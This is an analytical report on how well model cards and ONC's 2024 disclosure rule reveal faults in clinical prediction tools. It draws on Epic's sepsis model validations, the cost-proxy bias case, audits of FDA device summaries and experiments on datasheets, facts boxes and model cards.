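The table shows what a hospital committee could learn about six common faults by carefully reading a model card in which the developer has filled in every required entry honestly. Leaked information, in the third row, means an input that exists only because somebody already knows or suspects the outcome.

| Fault | Most relevant entries | What a careful reader would learn |
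|---|---|---|
| Different patients from those in the training data | Criteria for training data; relevance to the setting; external results | A hint, or a clear warning if the model did badly at a similar hospital |
| Proxy target that differs from what the hospital cares about | Value the tool produces; intended use | A hint if the developer defines the target exactly, otherwise nothing |
| Leaked information | None, because the required inputs cover only nine kinds of personal data | Nothing |
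| Subgroup gaps, meaning worse results for some groups of patients | Fairness results; make-up of the training data | A clear warning if the developer reports the right groups and the right outcome, otherwise little |
| Drift | Monitoring, local results and updates | A hint if nobody has tested the model recently, and a clear warning only after somebody does |
| Use outside the intended purpose | Intended use, patients, users and role; cautions | A clear warning if the wording is specific |

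A card is most useful against misuse, because the developer knows what it designed the model for and must disclose it, and the reader can compare the entries with the hospital's plans without using statistics. The main weakness is that a company has an incentive to describe the intended use broadly so that it can sell to more customers.

Leaked information is the hardest fault to find because it improves the test results. Suppose a sepsis model flags 80 of 100 patients with sepsis, but flags 60 of those 80 only after a doctor has suspected infection and ordered antibiotics. Its sensitivity is 80%, although staff learn something new about only 20 patients. Testing the model at other hospitals would probably not reveal the fault, because doctors there order antibiotics too. To find it, a reader would need the full list of inputs and the time of each alert relative to treatment.

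A card can also miss a subgroup gap because of the rule's minimum requirements. Developers had to describe how well the training data represented demographic groups, but ONC required this "at a minimum" only for characteristics that the model used as inputs. A developer that left race out of its model could therefore arguably omit the racial make-up of the training data from its description, even though the model may still be less accurate for some racial groups.

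### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

A truthful card may reveal little about a model that predicts the wrong thing. One example is the algorithm that ASTP/ONC cited in 2023, which predicted costs instead of health needs. Health systems used it to find patients for programmes that offer extra help with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the algorithm using the scores, diagnoses, test results and costs of primary care patients at a large academic hospital. The researchers could therefore compare each patient's score with both how ill the patient was and how much their care cost.

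The algorithm predicted costs as its developer intended, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. But the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile of scores, the cut-off for automatic referral, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. The scores reflected lower spending on Black patients, which is partly due to poorer access to care. If the hospital had referred equally sick patients regardless of race, the Black share of those referred would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

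A truthful card could have made this algorithm look fair. The developer could have reported that race was not an input and that the model predicted costs equally well for both groups. The only clue to the flaw would have been the word "costs" beside an intended use such as finding patients who need extra care. Even that clue might have been missing, because the developer might have satisfied the 2024 rule by calling the output a "health risk score".

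A reader who spotted the clue would still have had to ask whether spending reflects need equally well in every group, then check the answer against data on illness. Few hospitals would have thought to do this. The question was worth asking because the fault could be fixed. When the researchers and the developer tried a target that combined health with costs, the measured bias fell by 84%.

### What a reader can work out from the figures

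Honest accuracy figures still need some arithmetic before they are useful. Suppose a card gives a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. A hospital can work out the positive predictive value (PPV) for its own patients from the prevalence, the share of them who have the condition:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The table works this out for 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals.

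| | Hospital where 10% have the condition | Hospital where 2% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 16 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 47% | 14% |

The same card therefore describes a tool whose positive predictions are right nearly half the time at one hospital and about one time in seven at the other. To match the first hospital's 47%, the second would need a specificity of about 98%. A committee that knows its own prevalence can do this calculation in a few minutes, but only if the developer has reported both sensitivity and specificity at the cut-off the hospital will use, not just an AUC. The result is only a first estimate, because sensitivity and specificity vary between hospitals too.

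The hospital may then want to check the developer's figures on its own patients. Suppose it collects 50 patients who had the condition and the tool flagged 40 of them, exactly the 80% on the card. The usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.11

The true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 69% to 91%. If the tool had flagged only 35 of the 50, the hospital would have measured a sensitivity of 70%, with a margin of about 13 points, and still could not have ruled out the advertised 80%. To narrow the margin to 5 points, it would need about 246 cases, which at a prevalence of 2% means following about 12,300 patients.

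False alerts are much easier to check, because most patients do not have the condition. At the same prevalence, the 2,500 patients needed to find 50 cases include 2,450 without the condition, enough to measure a specificity of 90% to within about 1.2 points. A small hospital can soon tell whether a tool wastes its staff's time with false alerts, but it may take years to learn how many sick patients the tool misses. Subgroup gaps are harder still to check. If a fifth of the 50 cases come from one ethnic group, the hospital has only ten cases for that group and a margin of roughly 25 points.

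A developer with 50 hospital customers could pool 2,500 cases and measure sensitivity to within 1.6 percentage points. This is a good reason to make developers report test results, even to hospitals that can run their own tests. But the model could fail at one hospital even if the pooled figure is good, so the developer would also need to report how much the results varied between hospitals.

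## Studies of deployed tools and of what their developers disclosed

Epic wrote a document about its first sepsis model years before any federal rule required one. Hospitals that use Epic's software can read such documents, which the company calls model briefs, on a customer website. Independent researchers have also tested the model on hundreds of thousands of patients, so readers can compare Epic's figures with the results in hospitals and ask whether a better document would have warned those hospitals.

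### The first sepsis model at Michigan

Epic developed its sepsis model from 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The 2021 study that measured an AUC of 0.63 covered 27,697 adults who had 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers counted a stay as sepsis if it met a federal surveillance definition, or if a diagnosis code appeared together with signs of inflammation and organ failure within six hours.

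By that definition, 2,552 stays (7%) involved sepsis. At the threshold the researchers used, a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%). It caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709 (67%). Only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one case of sepsis.

Even that overstates how much the alerts could have helped. Only 183 of the sepsis patients the model caught had not received antibiotics promptly, so the hospital would have had to respond to alerts for about 38 patients for each one whose treatment an alert could have sped up.

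Epic's figure was higher partly because Epic identified sepsis by billing codes, which hospitals and departments apply differently, and partly because of timing. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told the University of Michigan that Epic had dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Epic's test therefore measured how well the model agreed with doctors who already suspected sepsis. The Michigan team left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

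### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the findings. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*, the company complained that the researchers had not calibrated the model for their own patients, had defined sepsis differently and had ignored two published studies of the model. Healthcare IT News reports that Epic also called the test hypothetical and the alert threshold too low.

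Changing the threshold or calibrating the scores to match observed risk would not have changed the AUC, which depends only on how the scores rank patients. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts but missed more than 67% of cases. Refitting the model's weights to Michigan's records could have changed the AUC. But if the model needed refitting before a hospital could rely on it, customers should have known that before switching it on.

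The researchers accepted that Epic had a stronger case about definitions. Epic also said that more than 2,300 hospitals and 48,000 clinics had access to its models and their documentation. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that it was secretive with customers, but it also means that hundreds of hospitals adopted the model even though they could read about it first.

### Results at other hospitals

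The Michigan result came from a single academic centre and could have been unusual. Researchers from three universities then tested the model on more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022 (University of Michigan, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC for each hospital, ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. The AUC was lowest, at 0.54 and 0.56, in the two hospitals where about 12% of stays involved sepsis, and highest in the two where fewer than 5% did. Nine hospitals are too few to establish the cause, but the pattern suggests that the model performed worst in the hospitals where staff most needed it.

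Michigan researchers re-examined the timing of the model's predictions in 2024. Across 77,582 admissions, the AUC was 0.62, almost the same as before. When they used only data from before patients with sepsis were tested or treated for it, the model did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). This is the most damaging result for the model's intended use, because an early warning has to come before staff act.

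Patel and colleagues combined the two Michigan studies with the nine-hospital one and got a pooled AUC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). The whole interval is below the range Epic reported. The model's rate of false alerts was less unusual. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work on sepsis alerts in emergency departments in which between 5.8% and 54% of alerts were right.

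Not every hospital got poor results from the first version. Wong and colleagues ran it silently alongside its successor at four health systems, and the first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. They used the same definition of sepsis at all four, so that cannot explain the spread. A hospital at the top of the range could have found Epic's brief accurate.

### The revised model

In 2022, the year after the first Michigan study, Epic changed the model to improve its accuracy (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2022). The timing suggests that published criticism contributed to the change. The new version uses a different statistical method and lets each hospital adjust it to its own past records.

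This time Wong and colleagues' results supported Epic's figures, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against Epic's reported 0.83 to 0.86. The new version outperformed the old one on every measure at all four health systems. It did nearly as well when the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90. In the cases it caught, the typical warning came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before that sign. An audit by age, sex, race and ethnicity found no major differences except those explained by how common sepsis was in each group.

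The researchers got Epic's figures from two of its employees in a Microsoft Teams meeting in February 2025. The 2024 rule had then been in force for nearly two months, but only selected users at customer hospitals could see the disclosures it required, so researchers who wanted to publish a developer's test results still had to ask for them.

Even with a high AUC, false alerts remained a problem. Over a whole stay, staff would have to assess four to eight patients to find one with sepsis. To catch one case that would begin within 12 hours, they would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found an even wider gap between per-stay and per-prediction results. The revised model's AUC was 0.86 when the researchers counted each stay once, but 0.62 when they counted each prediction, with about 24 false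 alerts for every true one. Either AUC would be accurate on a model card, and the 2024 rule let developers choose which to report.

All four health systems in the larger study had first adjusted the model to their own patients, so the study did not measure how the model performs without that step. Epic recommends using at least 35,000 hospital or emergency encounters for the adjustment, according to Patel and colleagues. A small hospital with 5,000 encounters a year would need seven years to collect them. Wong and colleagues also did not test whether the alerts saved lives.

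### Whether an honest card would have warned hospitals

The table reconstructs what Epic would have disclosed about the first model if the 2024 rule had applied when hospitals were adopting it and Epic had completed every required entry truthfully. It covers the most important entries and uses facts that became public later.

| Attribute | What Epic could truthfully have entered before June 2021 | Would it have warned a hospital? |
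|---|---|---|
| Value the tool produces | A sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 | No, because the entry did not have to explain how Epic identified sepsis or dated its start |
| Intended use | Early detection of sepsis in hospital patients | No |
| Known risks and limitations | Hospitals should adjust the model to their own patients first | Yes, if Epic had put it this plainly |
| Training data and their relevance | 405,000 encounters from a small number of hospitals | Slightly, for a hospital with unusual patients |
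| Use of listed personal data | Which of the nine kinds the model used | No, because antibiotic orders were not among them |
| Validity in test data | AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 | No, the figure would have reassured most readers |
| External validation | Either results based on the same definition, or "not available" | Only if the entry was empty |
| Local validity | "Not available" until a customer tested the model and told Epic | Only as a sign that nobody had checked |

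A careful committee might have noticed the advice about local adjustment or an empty external result, and tested the model before using it. But it could not have learned from the required entries that the model could score higher on accuracy by following doctors' suspicions.

Epic's brief for its sepsis model may have been more informative than the rule required. Stanford researchers read twelve of the company's briefs in March 2021, including this one, and found that each defined the outcome. Hospitals could therefore learn at least something about what the model predicted, and many used it anyway. Hospitals rarely publish decisions not to use a model, so it is unknown how many read the brief and decided against it.

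The rule would have helped more after June 2021. Epic could no longer have marked external results as unavailable. It would probably have had to add Michigan's AUC of 0.63 to the entries that every customer could see, so hospital committees would not have had to come across the finding in a medical journal.

The rule took effect in January 2025, and in August more than 100 organisations were still using the first version of the model. By then their software should have shown the poor external results, but no one seems to have published whether it did. The organisations may have kept using the model because nobody read the entries, because it worked acceptably at their hospitals, or because they were still preparing to replace it.

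### How Epic's other figures held up

The sepsis model attracted the most attention, but Patel and colleagues also found 22 external validation studies of Epic's other tools. The studies were published between January 2018 and August 2025 and covered more than 2.3 million patients. The table gives the results for every model with at least two studies.

| Model | AUC reported by Epic | Pooled AUC in external tests | Lowest and highest result |
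|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration (transfer to intensive care, or death) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 and 0.85 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54 and 0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51 and 0.76 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71 and 0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58 and 0.65 |

Epic's figure for the deterioration model was almost exactly right on average, and its figure for the readmission model was slightly too high. Its figures for the models of end-of-life care and missed appointments would have badly misled a hospital. A mortality model for intensive care scored 0.89 when tested by the only outside group to evaluate it, compared with Epic's figure of 0.90. Some of Epic's figures were accurate and others were not, and a reader of the briefs had no obvious way to tell which.

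Some of the low results come from studies of specific patient groups. The readmission model's score of 0.51 was for people receiving intravenous antibiotics outside hospital, and the deterioration model's 0.63 was for people with COVID-19. Two of the three end-of-life studies covered only cancer patients. Ranking people who are all seriously ill is usually harder than separating the ill from the healthy, so the choice of patients may explain part of the drop.

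Patel and colleagues also warn that researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing results, which would make the pooled figures too high. The figures could also be too low, since a famous product's failure makes a more striking paper than its success. Patel and colleagues excluded studies that did not report an AUC, and could not compare calibration because most studies did not report it.

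The variation between sites is a more reliable finding than any of the averages. In one study, the deterioration model's results ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals, even though its average matched Epic's figure.

### What Epic's briefs left out

*Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models* (Lu, Callahan and colleagues, 2022) examined how much of the information that experts ask for appears in the briefs that hospitals receive. The Stanford researchers merged 15 reporting guidelines into a list of 220 separate items and chose the twelve Epic models that customers used most. Two informatics experts and two clinicians each checked every model's brief against the list, and a fifth person settled disagreements.

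The typical brief contained 39% of the items that applied to it, and the twelve ranged from 31% to 47%. The shortfall is less serious than it sounds, because no reader needs all 220 items, and many are alternative accuracy measures or details of clinical trials. The briefs did much better against the short "Model Facts" label, one of the templates for ONC's list, averaging 74%.

The individual items are more informative than the totals. The table compares some of them with the 2024 rule, which came almost three years after the researchers collected the briefs.

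| Item | Briefs that included it | Position under the 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| How to use the model in clinical care | 12 of 12 | Required |
| Definition of the outcome | 12 of 12 | Required only in general terms |
| Summary of the training patients' characteristics | 6 of 12 | Required as a description of how well the data represent demographic groups |
| Separate results for groups of patients | 4 of 12 | Fairness results required, by a measure the developer chose |
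| External validation | 4 of 12 | Developer could mark it unavailable |
| How the model is updated | 5 of 12 | Developer could mark it unavailable |
| Sensitivity | 5 of 12 | Not specifically required |
| Specificity | 1 of 12 | Not specifically required |
| Confidence intervals or other measures of uncertainty | 0 of 12 | Not required |
| Calibration plot | 0 of 12 | Not required |

Epic already provided most of the information that was easy to write and did not reflect badly on the product. The rule would most clearly have added information about different groups of patients. It would also have shown when external results were missing, whereas a brief could leave the subject out. But it would not have filled the gaps that make accuracy hardest to judge. All twelve briefs gave an AUC, while at most one gave both the sensitivity and the specificity, which a hospital needs to estimate how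 many of its own alerts would be right. Eight gave a positive predictive value, which transfers poorly between hospitals.

The scoring was generous, since the researchers told reviewers to give credit when in doubt. A brief could pass the item on testing in a new setting by advising hospitals to contact a support representative. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% of their judgements. Copyright prevented the team from publishing the passages it based its scores on, so outsiders without access to the briefs cannot check the scores. The study covers only Epic's briefs as of March 2021. Epic has since revised them, and other companies' briefs may be better or worse.

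The study itself prompted some of those revisions. After reading an early version, Epic's data scientists added confidence intervals and more detail on the algorithms, and explained how they had handled missing data. This is the best evidence so far that readers can improve a developer's disclosure. These readers were specialists who had compared twelve documents line by line and told the company what was missing. No regulation had required the company to respond.

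Still, a more complete brief does not imply a better model. Of the twelve briefs, the one for Epic's missed-appointments model included the largest share of the items on the "Model Facts" label, at 89%. Yet in Patel and colleagues' review, that model had one of the largest gaps between advertised and actual accuracy. The comparison is imperfect because Lu and colleagues read the brief for the second version, while the advertised AUC came from the first. The brief for the deterioration model included 77% of the items, and that model performed almost as advertised. These are too few models to show whether completeness and accuracy are related.

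Lu and colleagues caution against reading much into the totals, because leaving out a sensitivity figure and leaving out a count of missing values omit different kinds of information. They also point out that accuracy results for separate groups would not reveal bias in the outcome a model predicts. The cost-prediction algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs could have passed such a check. A blank may only mean that a company tested its model and saw no reason to publish the result.

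### Public summaries of authorised devices

Researchers can audit medical devices more easily because the FDA publishes summaries of its decisions. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* describes an earlier audit in which 46.1% of the FDA's files included detailed performance data, 3.6% included patients' race or ethnicity, and 1.9% linked to a scientific publication.

More recent audits found similar gaps. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 95.5% of devices had no public information on the demographics of the patients in their tests, and 91.3% had no assessment of bias. The few existing assessments dealt mainly with sex and age. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 AI devices the agency authorised in 2024. It found that 15.5% of their summaries reported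 race or ethnicity, and fewer than a fifth gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity. The share reporting race or ethnicity is higher than in the earlier audit, but the audits covered different devices and may have counted differently.

The FDA may have seen far more than it published, so a summary without demographic data does not show that the maker had none or that the agency ignored the question. Experts may have examined a device closely even if its FDA summary is incomplete. A developer can also provide a complete set of source attributes for a model that no outsider has ever tested.

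More detail would not necessarily make the summaries more useful. In *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, Lui and Wang (2026) hypothesize that a summary can be full of technical and procedural information but give readers few ways to assess whether a device is fair. They say this still needs testing, but it is plausible and would also apply to long lists of attributes.

*A trustworthy AI reality-check* compared the public documentation of AI products certified in Europe with a checklist drawn from existing guidelines, and criticised the products' lack of transparency. The checklist includes several items the 2024 rule left out, such as all of a model's input variables, how the developer labelled its training data, and how the model compares with human experts. Like the American audits, the study covered only what companies make public, and the instructions for use that hospitals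 receive when they buy a product may contain more.

Disclosure can be poorer still for newer kinds of software. *A systematic audit of transparency and validation disclosure* scored commercial veterinary AI on what vendors published, weighting information by its importance to clinical risk. Imaging tools averaged 13.1%. Generative tools and those that listen to consultations averaged 1.8%, and more than half of them scored zero. Among imaging vendors, 36.8% cited peer-reviewed evidence, compared with 2.1% of the others. Veterinary medicine is a different market, but hospitals are buying similar generative tools.

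### Audits under the 2024 rule

*Electronic Health Record Developer Adherence to Federal AI Risk Transparency Requirements* appears to be the only audit of disclosures made under the 2024 rule. It examined what 35 developers reported in their public risk-management summaries about risk analysis, mitigation and governance, and about the eight characteristics, such as validity and fairness, that they were to consider under the rule. All 35 had been certified, but their reporting was inconsistent and often incomplete, and the summaries varied widely in structure and detail.

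Two of the published summaries contain wording that would fit almost any tool. Practice Fusion's *pDSI Intervention Risk Management Summary* opens by saying that the company prioritises safety, reliability and effectiveness, and that its practices align with the federal risk framework and with ONC's five aims for a good tool. eClinicalWorks' *Summary of Intervention Risk Management Practices* (2024) places the work under the company's quality management system and repeats the rule's definition of a predictive tool. More usefully for hospitals, it adds that not all of the company's AI features meet that definition, so some may have no source attributes.

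The rule let companies omit technical details, so vague summaries do not prove that they managed risk badly. The certification result is more troubling, because the summaries were the one part of the disclosures that certification bodies had to review. If incomplete summaries passed review, the source attributes, which nobody had to check, may well have been no better.

That remains a guess, because no published study seems to have examined the 31 source attributes themselves. It is not known how many fields developers filled in, how specific the entries were, or how often a tool had an external result. ONC could have found out with little effort. It required the software to indicate when any of the 11 optional entries was missing, so a few hospitals with different suppliers could have counted the blanks in an afternoon. Judging how specific the other 20 entries were would have taken longer,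 but Lu and colleagues completed a much bigger task with five people.

This gap weakens the case for repeal, which relied on "a lack of demonstrated clinical utility", in the words of The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). It is an equal problem for the rule's supporters, who cannot show that any set of entries was good.

It also left the office unable to tell which part of its policy had failed, if any had. If most entries were as vague as "supports care teams in discharge planning", the office needed a stricter standard and some checking. If they were specific but unread, it needed to get them to different readers or show them earlier. If they were specific and read but still made no difference, repeal was reasonable.

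A better study would also compare the entries with each hospital's own test results, which could show whether tools with no external result perform worse. From 28 December 2026, developers may remove the screens that display the attributes, so a hospital that wants to study the entries, or hold a developer to them, should save a dated copy before then.

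## Experiments: do readers given model information catch errors?

A hospital that switches off a bad model cannot know whether its committee would have done the same without reading the entries. An experiment can test whether such information changes decisions, because the researchers choose who gets it and know in advance which model, dataset or drug is worse. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on the 31 source attributes. The closest evidence comes from tests of explanations for single predictions, summaries of drug trials, descriptions of datasets, and model cards.

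### Explanations of a biased model's predictions

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised study, published in 2023, in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. They read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time.

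The clinicians also judged six patients after being shown a model's prediction for each. Three predictions came from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations, which mark the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the prediction. The table gives the change in accuracy from the 73% baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

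| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Without explanations, one prediction from the biased model did about as much harm as four from the standard model did good. Explanations recovered about 2.3 of the lost points, but the confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so they may not have helped at all. Even a 7.2-point improvement would leave about a third of the harm.

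Jabbour told the university that a clinician "has to understand what the explanation is communicating" as well as the explanation itself. According to Healthcare Dive, the researchers also thought clinicians' limited knowledge of AI might have stopped them from spotting the bias.

The study tested explanations of single predictions, whereas a card describes the whole model. The marks on an X-ray concern one patient, so a clinician has to work out from a few such images whether the model has a general fault. A card could state the fault directly, for example that the model overdiagnoses pneumonia in patients over 80, and a committee could read it before anyone used the model. The study therefore does not show that cards fail. If anything, it strengthens the case for stopping a faulty model before clinicians use it, because trained clinicians who had the patient's details did not reliably correct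 its errors.

Explanations have also added little in other work on medical images. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw an explanation, but the second gain was not statistically significant. It might also have come from looking at the same scans again, since the surgeons saw the explanations last. The review also includes a survey of 97 clinicians, who found explanations understandable and trustworthy, but such a survey cannot show whether they would have trusted a wrong prediction just as much.

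### Drug facts boxes

Structured information has worked much better for people comparing medicines. A drug facts box is a short table of what happened in clinical trials to people who took a drug and people who did not. Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and H. Gilbert Welch of Dartmouth Medical School tested it in two randomised trials published in 2009, using real data but made-up drug names. Wiencke describes the trials in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*.

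In the first trial, 231 adults saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs, one of which clearly worked better. Along with the advertisements, 109 of the adults got facts boxes and the other 122 got the standard list of risks and side effects. Afterwards, 70% of the facts-box group recognised that the better drug was a lot more effective, compared with 8% of the other group.

The second trial asked people to judge how well two drugs prevented heart attacks and deaths. 72% of people shown the boxes correctly identified how much a statin reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9% of the control group. In the control group, 65% overestimated the benefit by a factor of ten or more. The boxes also affected people's choices. HCPLive quotes the researchers as writing that most of the control group chose wrongly, "but when given the data, most made the right choice".

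These effects are very large, but the control groups had no figures on how well the drugs worked, so the trials cannot separate the benefit of the table from the benefit of the numbers in it. *Risk communication in tables versus text* (2020) makes the same criticism of most research on facts boxes. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People’s Comprehension* reports that a guideline on health information had only two small randomised trials to draw on and made no clear recommendation. This problem matters more for deciding how to lay out a disclosure than for deciding whether to require one, because a disclosure rule, like the tables in these trials, gives readers facts they would otherwise lack.

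The participants had several advantages over hospital staff reading source attributes. They compared two drugs for the same condition, using boxes that reported the same outcomes for both. They were adults aged 35 to 70 who answered by post, according to the health website The Doctor Will See You Now, so they presumably read at their own pace. The figures were also more trustworthy. Schwartz described the box as a summary of what the FDA knows when it approves a drug, whereas nobody had to check a developer's AUC.

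A facts box can accurately report the wrong outcome. Wang, Davis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* that the FDA approves many new drugs on surrogate endpoints, such as a laboratory measurement or a scan. Most of these have little or no correlation with how patients feel or how long they live. In 2008, the agency approved bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer because of a modest effect on tumour growth. A later trial did not show that the drug lengthened patients' lives, and the agency withdrew the approval in 2011. From an accurate box in 2008, readers could have understood the effect on tumours but not whether tumour growth was the right thing to measure. An accurate card for the algorithm that predicted health costs would have had the same limitation.

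### A datasheet for an unsuitable dataset

A datasheet describes a dataset's collection method, contents and suitable uses. In the experiment most like a committee's task, Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, gave 23 machine learning engineers a sample of 171 photographs of faces and a request from an invented chain of jewellery shops. The chain wanted software to detect faces in its security footage, and later to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour.

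Boyd had planted several problems in the training data. About 89% of the faces appeared to be white and 71% male, so a model trained on them might work worse for everyone else. The people in the photographs had not necessarily agreed to their use in training. Eleven of the 23 engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet that mentioned the demographic imbalance and the lack of consent. All 23 engineers spent about 25 minutes planning what to do while thinking aloud. Boyd counted how many raised an ethical problem before being asked about one.

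Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet (64%) did so, compared with four of the 12 without (33%). The groups were small, and if datasheets made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about 22% of the time. The sessions also took place in July 2020, during the protests after the killing of George Floyd. Race and policing were on many people's minds, which could have made the problems easier to notice in both groups.

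The recordings are more informative than the totals because they show how people read such a document. Ten of the 11 engineers opened the datasheet without encouragement. Three of them remarked on its length and closed it, but came back when they had questions about the data. One skimmed it, repeatedly saying "don't care", until reaching a question about whether anyone had analysed the effects on the people photographed. The answer was no, and the engineer said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable". ONC hoped hospital staff would react this way when they saw that a test result was missing. Another engineer took some comfort from the datasheet's existence, seeing it as a sign that someone had already discussed the concerns. A card with 31 completed fields could easily reassure a committee in the same way.

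Asking engineers directly also worked well. In the interviews afterwards, Boyd asked increasingly direct questions, ending with whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues. By the end, all 12 engineers without a datasheet had named at least one problem. The only person who never did had received a datasheet but not read it. A hospital could do the same with little effort by requiring its committee to answer a few direct questions about every tool, such as which outcome it predicts and who was missing from the training data. The datasheet may have mattered more for what engineers did next, since all four who considered finding a different dataset had received a datasheet.

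### Model cards and labels

Research on model cards has mostly measured readers' opinions and reasoning. In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) came closer than most to measuring a decision. They asked 38 AI developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals to choose between two AI models, once for describing photographs and once for subtitling speech. Participants first chose using short descriptions of the models. They then read about a real failure of such a system and about each model's risks, and could change their choice.

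For one pair of models, this information was the risk sections of their ordinary cards. For the other, it was a fuller report, written by a language model, that linked each risk to particular uses and suggested remedies. Three of the researchers scored the reasons people gave for their final choice. Developers and designers identified more risks and argued better with the fuller report, while the improvement for media professionals was not statistically significant. Developers changed their minds in 82% of cases with the fuller report and 76% with the ordinary card.

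Rao and colleagues deliberately paired models of similar quality, so neither choice was wrong. Their experiment shows that a better document can improve people's reasoning, but it doesn't show that one helps them reject a bad model. All participants also read about the failure at the same time as the documents, so many who changed their minds may have done so because of the failure. Developers and media professionals were less confident after reading, but the drop did not differ significantly between the two kinds of document.

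The ordinary cards in this experiment were also unusually good. Rao and colleagues examined 450,000 cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and found that only 14% mentioned any risks. Of those, 96% had copied the text about risks from a small set of other cards.

Most research with clinicians has used interviews. *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, 2026) reports interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. All 16 saw the same model described in three formats: a model card, a "Model Facts" label and TRIPOD-AI, a guideline for research papers.

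The clinicians liked the model card least and the first page of the Model Facts label most. But to judge whether the model suited the patient in front of them, they also wanted facts that the short label left out, such as how many patients were in the training data and which patients the developer had excluded.

The clinicians also struggled with the AUC. One clinician could work out what such measures meant but could not "immediately say whether it's good or not". They wanted the false positives and false negatives at the threshold they would use, figures that the 2024 rule let developers omit. Several doubted that they or their colleagues would have time to read about a model, and they expected people to skip or forget disclaimers. Mingels cites an earlier study in which clinicians did not understand the performance table on the Model Facts label either, and notes that nobody has thoroughly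 tested the label.

These interviews are useful for designing a card but provide little evidence about whether it would work. The clinicians all practised in specialist centres and had volunteered, so they were probably more interested in AI than most. Everyone saw the three formats in the same order. Nobody had to decide whether to use the model, so the most popular format may not be the one that helps people spot a fault.

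Patients' reactions to labels suggest that readers can easily give weight to the wrong facts. Zhu (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, showed 340 US patients pairs of labels for an invented smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. The labels varied in eight ways, and patients said which device they would trust more. The table shows how much some of these changes raised the chance that a patient would trust the device.

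| Change in the label | Increase in trust, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Adding regulatory approval | 19.3 |
| High instead of low accuracy | 16.6 |
| Adding that a health care provider checks the results | 15.5 |
| External instead of internal validation | 2.8 |
| Proactive instead of reactive safety audits | 0.1 (not statistically significant) |

The patients sensibly responded to accuracy, but they hardly cared whether the developer had measured it on outside data. The outside tests of Epic's models showed that where an accuracy figure comes from can matter as much as the figure itself. The strong effect of regulatory approval is also worrying, because readers might be reassured by seeing source attributes inside federally certified software, even though certification did not involve checking those attributes.

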